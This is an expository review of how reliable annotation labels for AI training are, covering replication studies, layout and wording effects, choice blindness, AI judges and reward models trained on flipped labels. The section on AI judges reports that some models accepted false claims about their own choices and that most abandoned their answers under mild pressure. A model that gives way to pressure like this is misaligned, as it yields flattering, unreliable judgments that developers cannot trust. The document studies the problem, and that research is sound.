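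These measures describe how much people agree within a group, and two groups can have equal internal agreement while giving opposite answers. To show a lasting difference in views, researchers would have to find that the gap between groups is larger than the gap between random groups of the same size, and that it reappears with new annotators from the same groups. Only 13 multiracial annotators remained after screening, so their result could easily change. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to separate sincere differences of belief from error and poor task design.

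### Collecting all the labels again

Disagreement between individuals matters less to a developer who averages many labels, provided that another group would produce the same averages. Inel and colleagues examined nine annotation tasks that researchers had repeated, including the news videos discussed earlier:

| Task | Repetition | Agreement within rounds | Combined labels across rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
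| Relevance of concepts to news videos (five tasks) | Three rounds, at least three months apart | 0.25–0.44 | Stable |
| Size or fit problems in clothing reviews | Five rounds, a week apart | 0.20–0.41 | Stable |
| Subject of tweets about disasters | Five rounds, a week apart | 0.59–0.72 | Stable |
| Similarity of word pairs | Three rounds over about 20 years | 0.50–0.59 | Mostly stable |
| Emotions in facial expressions | Four groups from different places | 0.13–0.50 | Unstable |

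Eight of the nine tasks replicated reasonably well, including several on which individuals often disagreed. The evidence is weaker than that count suggests, because five tasks used the same ten videos and annotators could take part in more than one round. Some of the stability may therefore come from people repeating their own earlier answers. The review and tweet tasks had new annotators each week, but only 20 items each. Inel and colleagues found no significant difference between the majority labels in different weeks, but a test on so few items could miss several changed labels. At least 68 people labelled each item, far more than a developer would normally pay for.

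Researchers first collected ratings of the word pairs around 2001, then twice more on Mechanical Turk almost two decades later. Normalised cross-replication reliability, calculated from the published figures, is 0.99 between the two later rounds but only 0.84 and 0.81 between the original round and each of them. The first annotators rated "Maradona" and "football" as much more similar than the later ones did, and the same was true of "Arafat" and "peace". Inel and colleagues attribute this to time and familiarity, which is plausible for people who had faded from the news, but the annotators and the platform had also changed.

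The facial expression labels, the one clear failure, come from a dataset that Wong and colleagues collected in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur. Annotators in all three cities used the same videos, platform and form, though their average pay ranged from $12 to $20 an hour. "Love" replicated well, with normalised values of 0.80 to 0.96 for the three pairs of cities. For "contemplation", annotators in Kuala Lumpur agreed strongly with each other (0.75), but the normalised value was only 0.14 with Budapest and 0.19 with Mexico City. A fourth, international group had the lowest agreement of all, at 0.13.

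Annotators can agree closely within groups but much less between them when each group has its own convention. Suppose one vendor teaches annotators to favour concise chatbot answers and another teaches them to favour thorough ones. The two rules pick the same response in 60 per cent of pairs, and each annotator follows their vendor's rule 95 per cent of the time. Two annotators from the same vendor will agree on 90 per cent of pairs, but two from different vendors will agree on only 58 per cent. With balanced labels, kappa is 0.81 within each vendor and 0.16 between them.

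None of the nine tasks involved choosing between chatbot responses or making moral judgments, so they don't show how often training labels replicate.

### Relabelling Anthropic's data

The most direct evidence on preference labels comes from Wu, who recruited 50 people on Prolific for an experiment on whether people notice when a researcher misreports their choice. Participants chose between responses from Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset, and their choices matched the existing labels only 56.1 per cent of the time.

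Participants made about 20 choices each, roughly 1,000 in total. If the choices were independent, the margin of error would be about plus or minus three percentage points. It would be wider if many participants saw the same pairs or if some participants were much more careless than others. The new labels probably match the stored ones more often than guesses would, but not by much. Replacing every stored label on the pairs Wu used with one from a new participant would change about 44 per cent of them.

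Wu compares the 56.1 per cent with the 63 per cent that Anthropic originally reported, but the two figures measure different things. By Wu's account, the original figure is how often researchers agreed with annotators, and the new one is how often a different crowd, using a different interface several years later, agreed with stored labels. The seven-point gap isn't evidence that the labels have deteriorated, because it could come from the people, the interface, the passage of time or the choice of pairs.

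The low match also doesn't show whether the old labels or the new ones are at fault. Kirk and colleagues report that 20 people supplied 80 per cent of Anthropic's feedback data. If those people shared unusual tastes, new annotators would often disagree with them even if everyone was careful and consistent. But the match could also be low if both groups had the same tastes and most of the pairs were close. If everyone chose the more popular response two thirds of the time, two people would match on about 56 per cent of pairs.

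A second new label for each pair would help separate these explanations. Kappa between the old and new labels is about 0.12 if the choices are balanced. If kappa within each collection were also 0.12, the normalised value would be 1 despite the low match. If the new participants instead agreed with each other on 70 per cent of pairs, kappa within their group would be 0.40. The low match would then have to come from unreliable old labels or a real difference between the crowds, and the developer would need repeat labels from the original annotators to tell which.

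### When the crowd changes

Few developers could recruit a similar group of annotators again, because few have recorded who they hired the first time. Kirk and colleagues found that only nine of 50 papers documented their annotators well, for instance with a demographic breakdown. Most of the annotators were American, English-speaking, aged 25 to 34 and educated to master's level, and often fewer than 100 people did all the annotation. In one OpenAI project, five people gave half the feedback, or about 10 per cent each on average, so a repeat collection could differ just because one of them had left.

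Recruitment platforms bring in different annotators, but comparing existing datasets doesn't show how much this matters. MultiPref used 189 fluent English speakers from Prolific and took their education into account. HelpSteer2 used about 1,000 people in the United States, recruited through Scale AI. The two groups labelled different pairs with different instruments, so Zhang and colleagues' figures can't isolate the effect of the platform. To measure it, annotators from both platforms would have to label the same pairs. The facial expression results suggest that annotators' country may also matter, and Inel and colleagues recommend repeating such tasks with separate groups of similar people and comparing the results. Aroyo and colleagues began doing this for safety, with a second set of 990 conversations labelled by people in India and the United States.

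Screening also changes the makeup of the annotator group. Researchers removed 19 annotators (15 per cent) from the safety study and 13 of 173 (8 per cent) from the set with Indian annotators. In a simulation by Ghafouri and colleagues, excluding less consistent annotators changed a substantial minority of harm verdicts, which suggests that screening can affect the labels as well as their reliability. A team that repeats a collection with a stricter screen may therefore mistake the effect of the screen for a change in opinion.

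Annotators may now also ask a chatbot which response is better, and this could be hard to notice. In *TaP*, language models agreed with each other on more than 90 per cent of samples. They agreed with people on roughly 80 per cent or more, about as often as people agreed with each other. If half of the annotators secretly used a model, and agreement was 90 per cent between models and 80 per cent for every other pairing, overall agreement would rise only from 80 to 82.5 per cent. A check on 300 samples couldn't reliably detect that increase, and a developer who did notice it might attribute it to better work.

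The labels could then change between collections because annotators had switched to a newer model, even if no annotator had changed their mind. Wong and colleagues suggest comparing a crowd with a small group of trusted annotators on the same items. If members of the crowd agree with each other much more than the trusted annotators do, they advise looking for collusion or oversimplified guidelines. Reliance on the same chatbot would produce a similar pattern, but only if enough annotators used it and its answers were much more consistent than those of different people.

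## Experiments that change the question, the interface or the recorded choice

Wu's comparison with Anthropic's stored labels changed the people, the interface and the date at once. An experiment can isolate the interface by showing the same items in two layouts and randomly assigning each annotator to one of them. Both groups should then include similar numbers of strict, lenient, careful and careless people, so if their labels differ by more than chance would produce, the layout is the cause. The same method works for wording, and it avoids the problem with the similar prompts in PluriHarms, which differed in content as well as phrasing.

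Chance differences between layouts can be larger than you would expect from the number of labels, because researchers assign each person, rather than each label, to a layout. If the share of tweets that annotators call offensive has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across people, two random groups of 180 would typically differ by about 1.6 points even with identical layouts, however many tweets each person labelled. Because nobody answers in both layouts, the method measures only an average effect and can't identify the individuals whose labels would have changed.

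### One screen or two

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, ran such an experiment with 3,000 tweets and 917 annotators in the United States. Everyone read the same definitions and then judged up to 50 tweets, deciding whether each contained hate speech and whether it contained offensive language. Only the arrangement of the two questions differed. Three people labelled every tweet in every layout:

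| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

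The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Splitting the questions over two screens raised the share of tweets labeled offensive by seven percentage points, more than four times the typical chance difference in the example above. At least seven in every hundred labels must therefore depend on the layout, and more if some labels changed in the opposite direction. One likely reason is that a person who sees both options together can tick one and move on, while separate screens require an answer to each question. Kern and colleagues suspect that the single screen is the most common layout because it needs fewer clicks.

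Smaller differences in the table are less certain. Annotators who answered the hate speech question second for each tweet used that label 1.4 points less often. Kern and colleagues report this as clearly significant (t = 5.93), but the gap is only about two standard errors even if labels from the same person are wrongly treated as independent.

These effects may not run in the same direction in other projects either. Kern and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues in which using one screen produced more offensive-language labels than using two (40 per cent against 34 to 35 per cent).

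Kern and colleagues also took the majority label for each tweet in each layout and compared these labels across layouts. For offensive language, alpha was 0.63 to 0.66 between the single screen and the other layouts, and 0.70 to 0.74 among those others. For hate speech, it was 0.48 to 0.60 for every pair of layouts. Layout can't explain all of this disagreement, because each layout's majority label came from a different three people, who would have disagreed somewhat even under the same layout. Collecting labels twice in one layout would have measured that disagreement. For offensive language, alpha between two such collections would presumably be at least 0.74, so moving to a single screen lowered alpha by about 0.1.

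The differences carried over into trained models. Kern and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an older language model often used to classify text, separately on the labels from each layout and compared the models' predictions on 750 unseen tweets. For offensive language, the model trained on single-screen labels agreed less with the others (alpha of 0.68 to 0.75) than they did with each other (0.86 to 0.90). It was also the least accurate, even when tested on single-screen labels, so a mismatch between training and test layouts doesn't explain its errors. Noisier training labels seem more likely. The loss in accuracy was modest, with a balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on offensive and inoffensive tweets) of 0.77, compared with 0.79 to 0.80 for the other models.

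Judging whether a tweet is offensive, yes or no, differs from choosing between two chatbot responses. But preference labels are probably also sensitive to wording and display, because Wu cites a study by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues in which simple changes to either shifted annotators' preferences.

### "Wrong", "forbidden" and "blameworthy"

Survey researchers have found that people are more willing to say that something should not be allowed than that it should be forbidden. Moral judgment labels might also depend on the choice of word. O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010), in *Wording effects in moral judgments*, tested this by randomly assigning 740 people to see the word "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy". Participants read 15 short stories and rated from 1 to 9 how far they agreed that their assigned word described the act. Half of each group saw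 "morally" before the word.

The adjective made little difference to the average rating, which was 5.81 for "wrong", 5.80 for "inappropriate", 5.59 for "forbidden" and 5.45 for "blameworthy". O’Hara and colleagues found no effect of wording on the stories about deception, about drunk drivers who did or didn't hit someone, or about keeping money from a lost wallet and having sex in public. The study was large enough to detect fairly small effects, so these null results are some evidence that any effect on those stories is small.

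Wording did matter for stories about disgusting eating habits, where adding "morally" lowered the average rating from 4.09 to 3.37, probably because many people consider sloppy eating bad manners but not morally wrong. If so, people were answering two different questions, and both sets of labels may be accurate. People also rated victimless taboo acts, such as incest between siblings, as less blameworthy than wrong.

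O'Hara and colleagues conclude that wording changed the strength of people's judgments rather than their direction, because none of these effects moved an average across the midpoint of the scale. But individual judgments can cross the midpoint even when the average doesn't. The reported standard errors imply that people's ratings of the eating stories had a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. If the ratings were roughly bell-shaped, adding "morally" would have reduced the share of people above the midpoint from about 34 to 23 per cent. A developer who kept only "wrong" or "not wrong" would then see about one label in nine change.

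The order of the stories had a larger effect than any word. Three stories were versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can kill one person to save five. In one version, the actor diverts a train onto a side track. People's average rating for the three stories was 3.73 when they read that version first and 4.90 when they read it last. By the same rough calculation, the share of people who disapproved overall would rise from about a quarter to nearly half. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong presented their dilemmas in the same order in both weeks, so a change of order didn't cause any of the reversals they found. Shuffling a project's items will spread order effects across the dataset instead of building them into the labels, as a fixed order would.

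The experiment may understate how much wording matters, because each participant saw the same term throughout. Someone asked 15 times whether an act is "blameworthy" could start to treat the word as a general term of disapproval. O'Hara and colleagues also warn that rating such varied stories may have biased the results towards finding no effect.

### Having a feature and breaking a rule

Swapping near-synonyms may be fairly safe, but developers often make a bigger change by asking annotators whether an item has certain features and then having a program apply the rule. In the Google safety dataset, for example, a "yes" to any of 16 questions marked a conversation as unsafe. This method relies on a plausible assumption, such as that a rule banning large dogs excludes exactly the dogs that people call large.

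*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) found that asking people which prohibited features an item has does not produce the same labels as asking whether it breaks the rule. The researchers wrote four rules, for office clothing, school meals, dogs in an apartment building and comments in an online forum, each prohibiting three features. One group of Mechanical Turk workers saw only the features and ticked those that were present, and the researchers counted any tick as a violation. Another group read the rule, decided whether the item broke it, and then ticked the features that justified the decision. Each rule had 2,000 images or texts, and 20 people per group labelled each one.

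People who judged directly whether the rule was broken found fewer violations. The average difference was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs. The groups differed significantly on 3.5 per cent of individual comments and 38 per cent of individual meals, rising to 63 per cent for the meals that people found hardest to agree on.

The group with the rule knew what the judgment was for, which might have changed what "large" meant to them. Balagopalan and colleagues therefore gave a third group the features along with some context, such as whether a dog would be out of place in a small indoor space, but the gap remained. Whether they asked about compliance or violation made no significant difference, and neither did the order in which people judged the rule and the features.

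Careless ticks could account for part of the gap. As in the safety dataset, a single tick is enough to produce a violation, so errors accumulate across the features in a way they can't with one question about the rule. Balagopalan and colleagues found that people shown the rule ticked 11 of the 12 features less often. But they were ticking reasons for a verdict they had already reached, so anyone who had found no violation had little to tick.

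Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt because a wrong accusation can harm someone, while a wrong description is only a wrong description. A person who weighs costs like this would report a violation only when

probability that the feature is present > cost of a false accusation / (cost of a false accusation + cost of a missed violation)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is one half. If a false accusation is twice as bad as a missed violation, the threshold rises to two thirds, and someone who is 60 per cent sure that a dog counts as large will call it large but won't say that it breaks the rule. This explanation is still a hypothesis. In *Study*, an MIT news article about the research, Balagopalan acknowledges that the team didn't explicitly test the cause.

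A model trained on the feature labels learns the stricter standard. For example, if 58 per cent of people see a prohibited feature in a school lunch, such as a high sugar content, but only 42 per cent think the lunch breaks the meal policy, a model that has learned the feature labels perfectly will flag it, even though most people asked about the policy would allow it. The same will happen to most lunches in which just over half of people see a prohibited feature. More feature labels would only help the model learn the wrong target more precisely. Testing wouldn't expose the problem either if the test labels also came from people who were asked about features.

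Balagopalan and colleagues trained models on each kind of label and tested them against people's direct judgments of whether an item broke the rule. Under all four codes, the models trained on feature labels were less accurate and wrongly flagged more items. The drop in accuracy was about as large as that from corrupting 20 to 40 per cent of the training labels. A developer could compensate by raising the threshold for flagging an item, but the gap between the two kinds of label varies across items and codes, and setting the threshold would still require some direct judgments.

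This assumes that systems should copy the direct judgment. Balagopalan and colleagues argue that they should, because such systems exist to reproduce the decisions people would make. A platform that wants its rules applied to the letter might reasonably prefer the stricter labels, but it should choose that strictness deliberately rather than get it by accident from the form of the question.

### Choosing between two items or rating each one

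In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared the two standard ways of collecting preferences by having the same experts rate items one at a time and choose between pairs. Fifteen specialists in Chinese painting, five for each of three genres, rated 50 paintings in their genre from 1 to 5 on qualities such as composition and brush technique. After two days' rest, they compared 612 pairs of the same paintings, with ties allowed.

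The experts agreed more when they compared paintings than when they rated them. Zhao and colleagues turned each expert's answers into a ranking and measured agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. It was 0.80 for comparisons and 0.70 for ratings. This measure favors the comparisons, because each painting appeared in about 24 pairs but received only one rating per expert on each quality, so the ranking from comparisons averages out more noise. When the researchers used the ratings to work out which painting would have won each of the 612 pairs, Fleiss' kappa was 0.31, against 0.37 for the direct choices. The gap may be partly due to the coarse scale, since two paintings of slightly different quality will often both get a 3.

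The experts always rated the paintings before comparing them, so they also knew the paintings better by the time they made the comparisons. Randomising the order would have separated the effect of practice from the effect of the format.

Comparisons took about 108 hours of the experts' time, and ratings took seven. Two experts' rankings correlated at 0.74 on average when they made comparisons and 0.62 when they gave ratings. For ranking many items, the difference in time matters more than the difference in agreement. By the Spearman-Brown formula, averaging two experts' ratings gives a reliability of 0.77, slightly higher than that of one expert's comparisons, in about an eighth of the time. If the experts' errors are independent, nine experts giving ratings would match five making comparisons, in about four hours instead of 36.

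Most preference datasets don't require a ranking of 50 items. A developer who only wants to know which of two responses is better needs one comparison or two ratings. The experts' median times were 21 to 28 seconds to compare a pair of paintings and 12 to 46 seconds to rate one, so a comparison would usually take no longer than two ratings.

Evidence from other tasks is mixed. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025), annotators agreed more when they saw the translations from the two best systems side by side than when they marked errors in one translation at a time. For other pairs of systems, the format with the highest agreement depended on the languages. Zhao and colleagues also cite a study by Bansal, Dang and Grover in which the same annotators' ratings and rankings disagreed on a substantial fraction of items. So even if annotators agree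 more in one format, they might pick a different winner in the other.

### Annotators who defend the answer they rejected

People often can't identify what influenced their choice. Wu recounts an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position, and they explained their choices by differences in quality that didn't exist.

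Wu mainly tested whether annotators would notice a misreported choice. The 50 participants each chose the better response in 20 pairs and had to justify about half of their choices. The justification page showed one response under the words "You selected this response as the better one." For four of the 20 pairs, it showed the response the participant had rejected.

Participants objected in only 18 of the 200 switched trials, so they missed 91 per cent of the switches. One participant had preferred an answer that linked the name "morning star" for Lucifer to the planet Venus. Shown the other answer, which claimed that Lucifer is itself a planet, the participant praised it for giving "specific and accurate information". Psychologists call failure to notice a switch choice blindness. They had earlier found a similar rate with photographs of faces (87 per cent), but a lower one with people's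 own moral attitudes (67 per cent).

"Undetected" here means that the participant didn't object, and the written justifications suggest that some people remembered more than this implies:

| Justification on switched trials | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Objected that this was not their choice | 18 | 9.0% |
| Described the response they had originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Described the switched response | 42 | 21.0% |
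| Too vague to match to either | 71 | 35.5% |

In a third of the trials, people justified the response they had actually chosen, perhaps because they hadn't read the page closely. Only a fifth of the justifications clearly defended the response the participant had rejected. Nine people who never objected during the task described the switch in a questionnaire afterwards. They may have kept quiet because they thought they had clicked the wrong button or saw no point in objecting. The exact proportions are uncertain because language models classified most of the justifications, and some justifications probably fit one response or the other by chance.

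Wu argues that it makes no practical difference whether annotators notice a wrong label if they don't object, because the label stays in the data either way. This is true for a developer who relies on annotators to catch errors. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, that was found only through manual inspection months after release. Correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples. Kern and colleagues worry that when a model suggests a label and a person reviews it, the reviewer may rely too heavily on the suggestion. Annotators who miss a reversal of their own choice seem unlikely to be good at catching other people's mistakes.

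Silent awareness matters a great deal, however, if the experiment is meant to show that people had no real preference. The experiment also didn't test whether people would make the same choice again. Participants chose once, before the switch, and that choice was recorded correctly. An annotator who would pick the warm reply to the panicking presenter every time, but who skims the next page, would miss the switch and still pass a retest. If another annotator chose by tossing a coin and remembered the result, he would notice and report every switch but fail about half of his retests.

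The result is evidence that people monitor their recorded choices poorly. It also makes unstable preferences somewhat more plausible, since someone with a strong view should be more likely to notice a reversal, but it can't be used to estimate how many labels would change on a retest. Wu lists retests as future work. These would need to use unswitched pairs, because in earlier studies people who accepted a switched face as their own choice tended to favour it afterwards.

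### Whether AI judges avoid the problem

An AI model comparing responses doesn't get bored or skip a page, but some models do accept a false claim about which response they chose. Wu ran a similar test on fifteen models, many of them already superseded. Each model chose between two responses and explained why, and Wu then calmly thanked it for choosing the other one. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5 per cent of the time, and the other six accepted it 4 to 33 per cent of the time.

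This task was easier than the one people faced, because the model's own answer was still in the text it was processing. In a harder version, the model gave its choice without reasons. Acceptance of false claims rose significantly in four of the fifteen models, fell in one, and stayed close to zero in six. The rise from near zero to over 50 per cent described in the paper's summary was in one model, DeepSeek-R1.

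The models did much worse when Wu reported their choice correctly but added that the other response was much better and that they should reconsider. Across the thirteen models with usable results, the median model switched 91 per cent of the time. Developers don't usually argue with an AI judge, so this may not affect ordinary labels, but it would matter if the prompt hinted at which answer somebody preferred. Wu didn't put people under the same pressure, so the experiment can't show whether they would have switched less often.

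Asking a model again without pressure gives a better comparison with human retests. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models label the 3,000 tweets that people had labelled in the layout experiment. They used twelve task designs, which differed in whether the model judged hate speech and offensive language together or separately, whether it saw one tweet or six at a time, and whether it had to state its confidence. Each model labelled every tweet three times in every design.

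The models mostly gave the same labels when rerun with the same design, with a median kappa of 0.91, but the median fell to 0.76 when the design changed. It fell even though the researchers had first taken each model's most frequent label over the three runs, which should have removed much of the random variation. A developer who checked an AI judge only by rerunning it would have missed most of this instability.

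A kappa of 0.76 is still higher than the agreement between human majorities across the five layouts, although each layout had different annotators while the model stayed the same. But the models' overall labelling rates varied more than the humans' did. Across the six designs without a confidence question, the share of tweets that a model labelled as hate speech had a standard deviation of 5.1 percentage points, compared with 2.7 across the human layouts. For offensive language, the figures were 4.6 and 3.3. The comparison is only approximate because no human annotator saw tweets in batches of six, as the models did in some designs. The choice of model mattered even more for hate speech. GPT-5.4 applied that label to 19 per cent of the tweets on average, and GPT-4o-mini to 40 per cent.

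Developers also cannot predict these shifts in models' labels from experiments on people. Asking both questions together lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by six points, but raised the share that models called offensive by nearly three points when the question about offence came first. Showing six tweets at once increased hate speech labels in three models and reduced them in four. Reiter and colleagues therefore recommend testing the combination of model and design that a project will use.

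*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) tested how a model's labels changed across rewordings of a single prompt about investors that were meant to keep its meaning. Replacing words with synonyms shifted the labels by 3 points, which was not statistically significant. Restructuring the clauses, a change most human readers would hardly notice, shifted them by 8 to 28 points relative to the other versions. One prompt can't show how common such shifts are.

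A model's stated confidence is of limited help in finding the labels that would change. Asking for it also changed the labels, raising the share of tweets labeled offensive by 2.3 points. Reiter and colleagues conclude that confidence doesn't measure stability across designs, though their figures are more favorable than this conclusion suggests. Stated confidence differed from actual agreement by an average of 5 to 6 points for agreement with a different design, 7 to 10 points for agreement with a repeat of the same design, and 16 to 22 points for agreement with an individual human annotator.

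## Reward models trained on altered labels

Labels that would change on a retest matter to a developer only if the changes would alter the trained model, and errors can cancel out over thousands of labels. To find out when they do, researchers change a chosen share of the labels in a dataset, train a reward model on the altered dataset, and compare it with a model trained on the original labels.

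### Random flips

Suppose that a share P of people prefer answer A, and that an accident such as a mis-click reverses each label with the same probability e. The share of labels in favour of A becomes

P′ = P(1 − e) + (1 − P)e

If P is 0.8 and e is 0.2, P′ is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between the scores is ln[P/(1 − P)], so it falls from 1.39 to 0.75, but A still scores higher. The formula rearranges to P′ − 0.5 = (1 − 2e)(P − 0.5), so the majority answer stays the same for every pair as long as e is below 0.5.

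Larger gaps shrink by a larger proportion. When 20 per cent of labels are flipped, the gap for a pair of answers that splits people 55 to 45 keeps about 60 per cent of its size, compared with only 29 per cent for a 99 to 1 split. No gap can exceed 1.39, because even when everyone prefers the same answer, a fifth of the labels favour the other one.

Flips also make each label less informative. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, studied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. For a simplified class of models and a loss that corrects for flips, they proved that the error is at most proportional to

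[1/(1 − 2e)] × √(d/n)

where n is the number of labels and d the number of adjustable parameters. To keep this limit constant, the developer needs 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels. That is 2.8 times as many at 20 per cent flips, 6.25 times at 30 per cent and 25 times at 40 per cent.

### Errors that don't cancel

Suppose that a fifth of the time annotators pick the longer answer without reading either one. If A is the shorter answer, its share falls to 0.8P. The table compares this error with random flips and with a third kind of error, in which people mostly go wrong on close calls. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) simulates this third kind by dividing the gap by a constant before drawing each label, though in its task annotators say which of two preferences is stronger. The table's figures for this kind of error use a constant of 1.84.

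| People who prefer A | Labels for A after 20% random flips | With errors mostly on close calls | With a fifth of labels going to the longer answer, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 53% | 53% | 44% |
| 80% | 68% | 68% | 64% |
| 99% | 79% | 92% | 79% |

Only the habit of picking the longer answer changes which answer wins. When between 50 and 62.5 per cent of people prefer the shorter answer, the habit makes the longer one win, and collecting more labels would only make this wrong result look more certain. A reward model can fit such labels by adding points for length, which the language model then gains by writing longer answers.

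Position bias is easier to deal with. The reward model isn't shown which answer was on the left, so if the developer shuffles the sides, an annotator who clicks left regardless of the answers a fifth of the time has the same effect as randomly flipping 10 per cent of the labels. But if one model's answers always appear on the left, this habit raises the reward for that model's style.

Error rates can also vary by topic. If 5 per cent of labels are flipped for recipes and 40 per cent for medical questions, the right answer still scores higher on both topics, but close medical pairs keep only a fifth of their reward gap, while close recipe pairs keep nine tenths. Training therefore has far less effect on medical answers. If more than half of annotators misread an item, as could happen with a technical request about reactor controls, the majority label is wrong.

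### Swapping labels in Anthropic's dataset

Wu trained reward models on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset after swapping 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50 per cent of the 160,800 training labels at random. Wu used two models, DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (about two billion), and repeated each condition with five random starts for DeBERTa and three for Gemma. Wu tested every trained model on 8,552 unaltered pairs.

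The main measure was the reward margin, the average gap by which a model scores the preferred answer above the rejected one. On a fitted curve, the margin halved at 16.3 per cent corruption in the smaller model and 32.6 per cent in the larger. Under the flip formula, a pair that splits 80 to 20 loses half its gap at 22 per cent flips, and no pair should need more than 25 per cent. The larger model's figure is above that limit, possibly because Wu tested no rate between 30 and 50 per cent, or because one pass through the data was too little training for the gaps to reach full size even with clean labels. The difference between the two models is therefore weak evidence that larger models tolerate more noise.

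A smaller margin isn't necessarily harmful. If every gap halves and the developer also halves the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the best language model is the same as before. A change in which answer scores higher is more serious. These are the smaller model's results:

| Labels swapped | Fall in accuracy on test pairs | Test pairs ranked differently from the clean model |
|---|---|---|
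| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

With 10 per cent of the labels corrupted, accuracy barely changed, but the model reversed its ranking of one pair in nine. This could happen if about 6 per cent of the pairs went from right to wrong and 5 per cent from wrong to right. Some of these reversals would probably have occurred without any corruption, since models trained on the same labels from different random starts also rank close pairs differently.

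Random errors in the labels also biased the model towards longer answers. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 at 30 per cent corruption. At 50 per cent, the labels contain no information about quality, but the model still tended to rank longer answers higher, with a rank correlation of 0.39. This is probably because a tendency to score by length becomes more prominent as the labels contain less information about quality.

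### Clear pairs and close ones

Wu then swapped 30 per cent of the labels, choosing either the pairs with the widest score margins or those with the narrowest. Swapping the wide-margin pairs changed the smaller model's ranking on 23 per cent of test pairs, while swapping the narrow-margin pairs changed it on 40 per cent, nearly as many as training on random labels did. Swapping the narrow-margin pairs also almost eliminated the reward signal in both models.

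People waver most on close calls, as the kidney studies found, but Wu's swap was much more severe than wavering. It reversed every label in the close group, so the training data consistently favoured the answers that had previously lost. If people chose each answer half the time, collecting the labels again would change about half the labels in that group, or 15 per cent of the whole dataset. The changes would go in both directions, and the new labels would be no less accurate than the old ones.

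Close pairs can also harm a reward model when no labels have been artificially swapped. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that the 20 per cent of pairs with the weakest preferences significantly worsened a reward model's performance on test data, and that reversing labels that appeared to be wrong improved it. Keeping only the clearest pairs does not solve the problem, because a model trained on the strongest preferences quickly reached zero training error and learned surface patterns.

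### Choosing the best of 64 answers

To test whether corrupted reward models lead to worse answers, Wu had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. Each reward model picked the answer it scored highest from the first one, two, four and so on up to all 64, and the model trained on clean labels scored the chosen answers. With clean labels, picking from 64 answers raised the score by 0.335 over a random answer. The gain shrank as corruption increased and was effectively zero at 50 per cent corruption.

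The corrupted models' own scores still rose with the number of answers. Wu calls this an illusion of optimisation, but it would happen with any scoring rule, even a random one, because the highest of 64 numbers is usually higher than the highest of two. A rising reward score is therefore not evidence of better answers, whatever the quality of the labels.

The loss at 50 per cent is also unsurprising, since swapping half the labels at random leaves nothing to learn. The gradual decline at lower rates is more informative, but its size is uncertain because the clean reward model judged the answers. That model had learned from Anthropic's original labels, including their errors, so the test favours models that share those errors. When the clean model picked the answers, it was also scoring its own choices. Human judges, or a reward model trained on separate data, would have given a fairer comparison.

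### Do reward models tolerate 30 per cent flips?

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) randomly flipped labels in four preference datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to seven billion parameters on the altered data. They report that performance was unaffected until 30 to 40 per cent of the labels were flipped. At 30 per cent, the models kept between 78.9 and 95.4 per cent of their original accuracy.

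Those percentages overstate how much the models kept, because guessing is right half the time. A model with a clean accuracy of 70 per cent could keep 71 per cent of it by guessing. If it kept 78.9 per cent, its accuracy would be 55 per cent, and it would have kept only about a quarter of its lead over guessing. Wu's smaller model lost 4.5 points of its 17.4-point lead at 30 per cent corruption, so it kept about three quarters.

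The results also don't show that larger models withstand altered labels better. On Anthropic's data, the seven-billion-parameter base model kept 78.9 per cent of its accuracy, while the 350-million-parameter model kept 88.6 per cent. The developer's chat-trained version of the larger model kept 92.7 per cent, but its chat training had included some of the same data.

Shen and colleagues found, as Wu did, that flipping labels made the models less confident without making them confidently wrong. The predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5, as the flip formula implies. In one case, the model had been overconfident, so this shift brought its probabilities closer to the true success rate and reduced the average error from 0.183 to 0.086.

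Newer work with larger models or more data also finds that reward models can withstand random noise. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced some of the graded preferences in HelpSteer2 with random ones and trained an eight-billion-parameter model. Its score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, was 80.4 per cent when a quarter of the labels were random, 75.7 per cent when half were, and 53.2 per cent when all were. These proportions of random labels aren't comparable with proportions of swapped labels, since a random replacement can match the original. Safety scores fell less than reasoning scores, so even uniform noise can lower scores more on some topics than on others.

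In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6 per cent of 300,000 simulated labels differed from the noiseless ones. The predicted relationship between training and reward still held, though slightly less tightly. The errors came from the Bradley-Terry model used to simulate the labels, so they fell mainly on pairs with similar scores. The paper suggests that more comparisons are needed for such noise to average out.

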